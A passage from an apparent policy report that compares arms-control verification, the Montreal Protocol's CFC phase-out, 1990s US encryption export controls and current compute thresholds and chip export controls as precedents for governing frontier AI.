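The United States and Russia limited their own arsenals through a separate series of agreements. The last was New START, which took effect in 2011. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists the treaty's limits for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

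In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but by January he said, "If it expires, it expires," as the Nuclear Threat Initiative recounts. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

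Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

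### What inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors work partly by accounting for material. Suppose an enrichment plant receives 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. If the plant produces 100 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4%, that fuel contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235. The leftover uranium must contain the other 3.1 kilograms. If inspectors find much less, the operator may have diverted some.

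*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the IAEA's other methods as on-site inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental sampling. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and analyze the dust. In early 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, above the 60% that Iran had declared. Iran called this an accidental fluctuation.

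Chemical weapons inspectors count shells, watch them being destroyed, and test samples for nerve agents and their breakdown products. At commercial plants, they compare production records with declared amounts of listed chemicals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors also have the right to question staff.

Inspectors can measure much less at a fermenter, the heated tank in which factories grow microbes, than at a uranium enrichment plant. An enrichment plant needs many centrifuges and a supply of uranium, and it leaves traces that are hard to clean away. Microbes multiply, so a vial small enough to go missing unnoticed can fill a large tank within days, and inspectors learn little from weighing what enters and leaves. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine one month and for a weapon the next, and workers can sterilize it in between.

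Fermenters used to make biological weapons can be hard to tell from civilian ones, as Iraq's Al Hakam plant shows. Iraq told UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War that the plant made animal feed, but it had made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. Inspectors became suspicious largely because Iraq had imported far more growth medium, which feeds microbes, than its hospitals could use. Iraq gave a fuller account only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

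### Openness and security

Governments often refuse the better inspections that would seem to solve these problems. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to detect cheating, but openness also reveals military secrets. The two sides cannot agree if the inspections needed to reassure one would leave the other vulnerable to attack.

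In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon and a rival watches it. In each round, the secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the rival learns of it at once. If it fails, the rival still notices the attempt with probability *τ*. Cheating ends the agreement once the rival finds out, and the cheater loses its benefits, which are worth at most *S*. *G* is how much better off the country would be with the new weapon than under punishment. Leaving out a small discount for future rounds, the country will keep the agreement if

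(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. For example, if *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *G* = 60 and *S* = 10, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9*τ*, so the rival must be able to detect at least 44% of failed attempts. This minimum is higher for a more tempting weapon.

There is also a maximum level of inspection, above which the rival learns so much that it would do better to use the information in an attack than to keep the agreement. If that maximum is 60% detection, any level between the 44% minimum and 60% will work, but if it is 30%, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspections reveal nothing of military value, the two sides can always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

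Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programs but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

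The theory also accounts for some successes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on armies or aircraft, because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defenses were. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were harder to count from space because they were mobile. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted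 ones.

Iran's current refusal to restore IAEA site access also fits the theory. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). A country that has just been bombed has good reason not to show anyone what survived. But Iran would also refuse if it were hiding a weapons program, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true.

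Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the difficulty of checking a deal matters only once two countries are willing to make one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman would answer that rivals can still save money by limiting weapons, and that good monitoring removes the need for trust.

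The end of New START supports the critics on one point. The United States and Russia had solved the inspection problem and inspected each other's bases for nine years, but they let the treaty lapse when relations collapsed. Trachtenberg's stronger claim is harder to accept, since Washington and Moscow reached their earlier agreements while each was trying to defeat the other's political system.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

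*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, draws on a second theory, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, and the theory concerns two properties of such technologies: how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, an agreement needs closer inspections. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors will see many things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

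| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements that rely on spies or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: agreements with close inspections | Modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: almost no working agreements |

Uranium enrichment looks much the same whether the product is for a reactor or a bomb, but countries can accept close inspections because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about their tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology is the most difficult to inspect, because its military use is hard to recognize and inspectors would see the secrets of a large industry. Chemical weapons fall in between. Armies used them for few purposes, but the chemical industry is enormous, and companies pressed for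 limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

The theory complicates the comparison between the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspectors partly because biology is hard to inspect, so adding inspectors might not have brought it up to the standard of the chemical treaty.

### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe place AI with biotechnology among the technologies hardest to control by agreement. Inspectors can't tell military AI systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings, and AI is spreading through so much of the economy and the armed forces that few governments would allow such inspections. They suggest restricting what countries do with AI instead of what they build, although other countries would then discover a violation only after it had caused damage.

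Coe and Vaynman did not discuss AI, but their theory suggests that the prospects for an AI agreement would depend on what it restricts. Governments can find large data centers by satellite, so a limit on building them might need few inspections. Checking compliance with a limit on what the computers inside may do would require access to commercial and perhaps military secrets.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that countries are unlikely to control AI in general. It argues that a project to build superintelligence is different, because it would need exceptionally large data centers and the economy would not yet depend on the result. It concedes that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many sites or with far less computing power. Such a project would already be hard to identify, because companies use their largest data centers for ordinary commercial models, and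 overhead images don't show which models they are training inside.

*The Manhattan Trap* also disputes that countries are bound to race. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each did better by continuing whatever the other did, but the paper argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that a country would prefer to stop if its rival stopped. In its illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification might be enough. But this depends on both governments believing that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. A government that expects to control superintelligence would assign very different numbers.

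Other writers disagree about whether nuclear methods would work for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports researcher Mauricio Baker's view that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on computer chips, which they can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip controls partly modeled on the nuclear and chemical treaties.

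Chips resemble enrichment equipment in that training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them and a great deal of electricity. They also resemble fermenters, because the same chips can do permitted work one week and forbidden work the next. Once a model exists, its weights are as hard to account for as a vial of bacteria. The nuclear precedent is therefore much more useful for limiting the training of new models than for controlling existing ones.

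In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker also judged governments less willing to accept expensive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority. He thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

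## Ozone-depleting chemicals and encryption software

Two cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s are better evidence than arms treaties of what happens when a restriction takes away something that ordinary companies sell, because weapons have few private buyers. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they kept to the agreement. Over much of the same period, the United States tried to stop exports of strong encryption software, but it largely gave up in 2000.

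### What CFCs did and who made them

CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic. They are also very stable, which is why they damage the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and high in the atmosphere it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

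Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Clouds that form in the extreme cold there speed up the destruction.

Hundreds of millions of people owned something that contained CFCs, but few companies made the chemicals, because making them requires a plant that can handle highly corrosive ingredients. In the mid-1980s there were five producers in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. A government could therefore control the total supply by regulating a few factories and monitoring imports, without inspecting people's homes.

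### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. The first schedule only required richer members to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% in 1993 and by half in 1998. But members could vote to tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without every country having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996.

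Each country had to limit both its production and its consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. For example, a country that made 100 tons, imported 20 and exported 50 would have consumed 70 tons. Officials could calculate consumption from factory and customs records.

Trade rules put pressure on countries to join the treaty, because those that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from nonmembers within a year, and later had to stop selling to them. They also agreed to refuse nonmembers' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

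The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and later a 2010 deadline for CFCs. The original text promised them little more than technical assistance, and China and India did not join. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for new equipment and training. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By December 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*, a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. That is about $125 million a year, very little for a treaty that changed several worldwide industries. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 members agreed on another $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it unspent money from earlier.

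### Whether substitutes explain the success

A common objection is that the treaty succeeded only because industry already had replacements in sight. There is much truth in this. In 1986 DuPont indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years, and that September it endorsed international limits. Spray cans could already use other gases, and HCFC-22, one of the later replacements, had been used in air conditioners for decades.

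But the most important substitute, HFC-134a, which replaced the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners, went into commercial production only around the end of 1990, three years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but stopped in about 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and, without it, nobody would pay several times as much for a coolant that worked no better. The treaty created a market for substitutes by making the old coolant scarce. Some users also found unexpected alternatives. In January 1988, AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent derived partly from orange peel.

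The prospect of substitutes helped governments agree to cut CFCs by half, and the cut then brought the substitutes to market, which made a complete ban acceptable. The objection is strongest where replacements came slowly. Treaty members allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the ban, and they granted American strawberry growers repeated exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. The treaty never required anyone to give up refrigeration, and it might well have failed if it had.

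The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damage ozone, though less. The HFCs that followed do not, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.

### Results

Every country has joined the treaty, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5% of the listed chemicals. The ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A scientist quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) said that without the treaty, continued emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire layer by mid-century.

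The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and reported that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

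The treaty also has an exemption that still lets companies make the banned chemicals as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically leaks and find that production is rising. If nothing changes, they expect this to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

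### The illegal CFC-11

Members reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, after 2006. The amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old foam leaked less of it. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018).

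Montzka and his colleagues had two further clues that someone was releasing more CFC-11. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. And at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that carried more CFC-11 now also carried more of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase, and old buildings could hardly have begun leaking so much faster. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

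Two months later, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. EIA's researchers had posed as buyers. According to Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs*, producers and traders told them that most Chinese foam makers still used CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper. Companies can therefore still profit from using a banned chemical even when its substitute is good enough for most of the world.

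Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then used frequent air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the polluted air back along the winds. At least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions came from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers could not locate the rest because there are too few stations near other possible sources.

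China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Chinese officials also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, although their inspectors found far less of the gas than the air measurements implied. According to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), worldwide emissions averaged 56,000 tons a year in 2008–2012, rose to about 70,000 in the years of the violation, and fell to 52,000 in 2019. Eastern China's emissions rose from about 7,000 tons a year to 15,000, then fell to 5,000.

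This was the treaty's first known major violation. It had probably gone on for five years before scientists announced it, and it ended about a year after the announcement. It left between 90,000 and 725,000 tons of extra CFC-11 in new products, mostly foam, which will leak the gas for decades. Montzka called the episode a major test that the treaty appeared to have passed.

The measurements depend on continued funding, which governments have been slow to provide. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November, treaty members discussed adding stations to measure the controlled gases in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the terms.

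### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States government had long treated strong encryption as a military technology. In the early 1990s, encryption was on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department license to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a large influence on who got one. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

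The government set its limits by key length. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible combinations, while a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

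Researchers soon broke the weak version. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the 40-bit browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

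### PGP and the courts

By then anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it for free. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which encrypted email and files. He rushed to release it because the Senate was considering a bill that urged companies to let the government read encrypted messages. Friends and strangers posted the program on the internet, and people overseas were soon using it. The federal government spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

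The export rules covered software but not books, and PGP's supporters took advantage of this. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's complete source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program, without anyone exporting a file.

Other Americans challenged the distinction in court. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a textbook by Bruce Schneier, the security writer who later criticized Project Glasswing. The State Department let him export the book but not a disk containing the book's code, and a judge dismissed his suit in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In his case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional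 restraint on publication. It withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government then changed the rules, so the court never issued a final ruling. In April 2000 another appeals court, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones, as an alternative to the encryption it wanted to restrict. The chip used an 80-bit key, much longer than the export limit, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. Police with a warrant could collect both halves and listen to calls.

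Few people wanted encryption to which the government had a key, and foreign customers had even less reason to want it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users of the Clipper chip could prevent police from recovering the key. The chip attached a block of data to each call for police to use in recovering the key, but it checked that block with only 16 bits. A user could try about 65,000 false blocks until one passed, then talk with strong encryption that police could not decrypt. By 1996 the chip was effectively dead, though officials went on promoting other schemes for keeping copies of keys.

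### Why the rules changed and what they had achieved

American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 an industry group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, predicted losses of up to $60 billion a year and 200,000 jobs by 2000. Companies that wanted the rules lifted had paid for the forecast. That same year the National Research Council, which had studied the matter for Congress, thought the losses were almost impossible to estimate but were plausibly at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

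American encryption products did have foreign competition. The methods behind modern encryption had been in public journals since the 1970s, and in 1995 an Australian programmer, Eric Young, began giving away software that performed Netscape's encryption at full strength. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

The government relaxed its export controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post source code online after notifying the government. Some reporting requirements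 and bans on sales to a few countries remained.

The controls did have an effect while they lasted. For several years most people outside North America used the browsers they had, which came with 40-bit keys. Some companies sold the weak version to Americans too, to avoid maintaining two products. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, even as it recommended relaxing them. This presumably let the NSA read messages easily for several more years, although people with something serious to hide could use PGP. Only people with access to secret records could say how valuable those extra years were.

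The policy also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-strength keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### Which parts of AI resemble each case

The most obvious difference between CFCs and encryption software is that CFCs are physical goods. A smuggler has to buy them from a factory and carry them past customs, as smugglers did in Miami in the mid-1990s, whereas anyone with a copy of PGP could make a million more. CFC users could also switch to another coolant that kept food just as cold, but weak encryption can't replace strong encryption because users want it for its strength. Governments can also detect emissions from a secret CFC plant in the air over Hawaii, while copying a program leaves no trace they can measure.

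The cases also differ in other ways. Nearly all governments came to support the limits on CFCs, but the United States had trouble persuading even its allies to restrict encryption as tightly as it did. People got a safer atmosphere by giving up CFCs, whereas giving up strong encryption made their messages easier to steal. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. But even a worldwide ban on encryption would have had to stop every capable programmer from using published mathematics.

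Frontier AI has something in common with both.

| | CFCs | Encryption software | AI chips and data centers | Downloaded model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few chemical companies | Any skilled programmer | A few chip manufacturers | A few developers |
| Who can copy it | Nobody without a factory | Anyone | Nobody without a factory | Anyone |
| Substitute | New coolants and solvents within a few years | None of equal strength | Older chips, which are slower | Hosted models, for many uses |
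| Signs of a violation | Gas in the air | Almost none | Buildings, power use and sales records | Almost none |

Chips are the closest match to CFCs, and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. The comparison is weakest on detection. CFC-11 has no natural source and new production was supposed to be almost zero, so a surplus in the air suggested a violation. A cap on AI training would leave most computing legal, so no distant observatory could spot a violation in the same way.

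Downloaded weights are more like PGP, and developers in several countries publish them. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, has cited the encryption precedent in the debate over pausing AI. But the precedent applies much better to copying models than to creating them, since Zimmermann could write PGP by himself and nobody can train a frontier model alone. The court rulings also might not apply to weights. Judges protected source code partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way.

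Limited success like that of the encryption controls would also be less useful for AI. Weak default settings helped the NSA because it wanted to read the messages of large numbers of ordinary people and organizations, most of whom never looked for stronger encryption. A government worried about someone using a model to build a weapon has to stop the few people who will look for a way around the restrictions, and the encryption controls didn't stop such people from downloading PGP.

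## Limits on computing power and chip exports

Like CFCs, advanced chips come from a few factories, and a developer needs thousands of these chips to train a frontier model. Governments have used this chokepoint in two ways. Some laws require scrutiny of models based on the computing power used to train them, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

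Developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, but they can calculate in advance how much computation the training will take. A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

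Al Ramiah and colleagues favor limits based on computing power because it is objective and lets a regulator act before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But they concede that computing power is only an indirect measure of risk, and its link to risk has weakened. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer.

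California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024, when he vetoed a safety bill that applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

### Why officials can count chips

A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and most of them rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from very few suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the finished model.

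Officials could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data center. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various controls are. It finds no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers. But it gives monitoring of personal computers and chips that report their own location its lowest rating, which is for measures that lack even a working prototype.

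The chokepoint may also weaken. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. Chips that companies have already sold are also much harder to find than those still leaving the factory.

### Thresholds in law

Four measures have used training compute to single out powerful models.

| Measure | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
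|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Tell the government about the training and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
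| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

President Trump revoked the American order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued and before the Commerce Department had finished writing detailed reporting rules. The European and state thresholds are in statutes, which are harder to repeal. Exceeding the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, and the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

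None of these measures is a capability cap, because they set conditions on training above a threshold but don't ban it. No country appears to have enacted a law that forbids training above a set amount of computing power, although draft AI treaties propose such a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The laws allowed this, so they show that governments can require paperwork from developers above a threshold, but not that developers would obey an order to stop there.

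The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, came a little closer to a prohibition because it would have required a license to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

### Chip export controls on China

The export controls on chips forbid some sales, but only to certain buyers. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to send the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rule covered chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with versions for China that were almost as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

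A year later the department closed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also covered the slower-connected versions. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024 the department tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

The Trump administration then tightened export limits before loosening them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licenses for the much more powerful H200, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to customers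 in the United States. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

By then China was limiting imports itself, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. An American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for China to let them into the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000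 each.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained chips without permission. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20. Such estimates are rough because they rely on court cases, sellers' advertisements and interviews with traders. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in more chips in a year than a frontier training run needs, though they sold them to many different buyers.

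The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. It reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

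Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, which can train the same models on chips they rent abroad as on chips they own in China. The controls on shipments did not stop these rentals because the chips stayed outside China.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals, and the rule took effect three days later. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a license. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security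 exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit on remote access is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule counts linked data centers together to stop companies from splitting a large order among several sites.

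The rule is therefore strict as written, but its enforcement depends on officials who have other priorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

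### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

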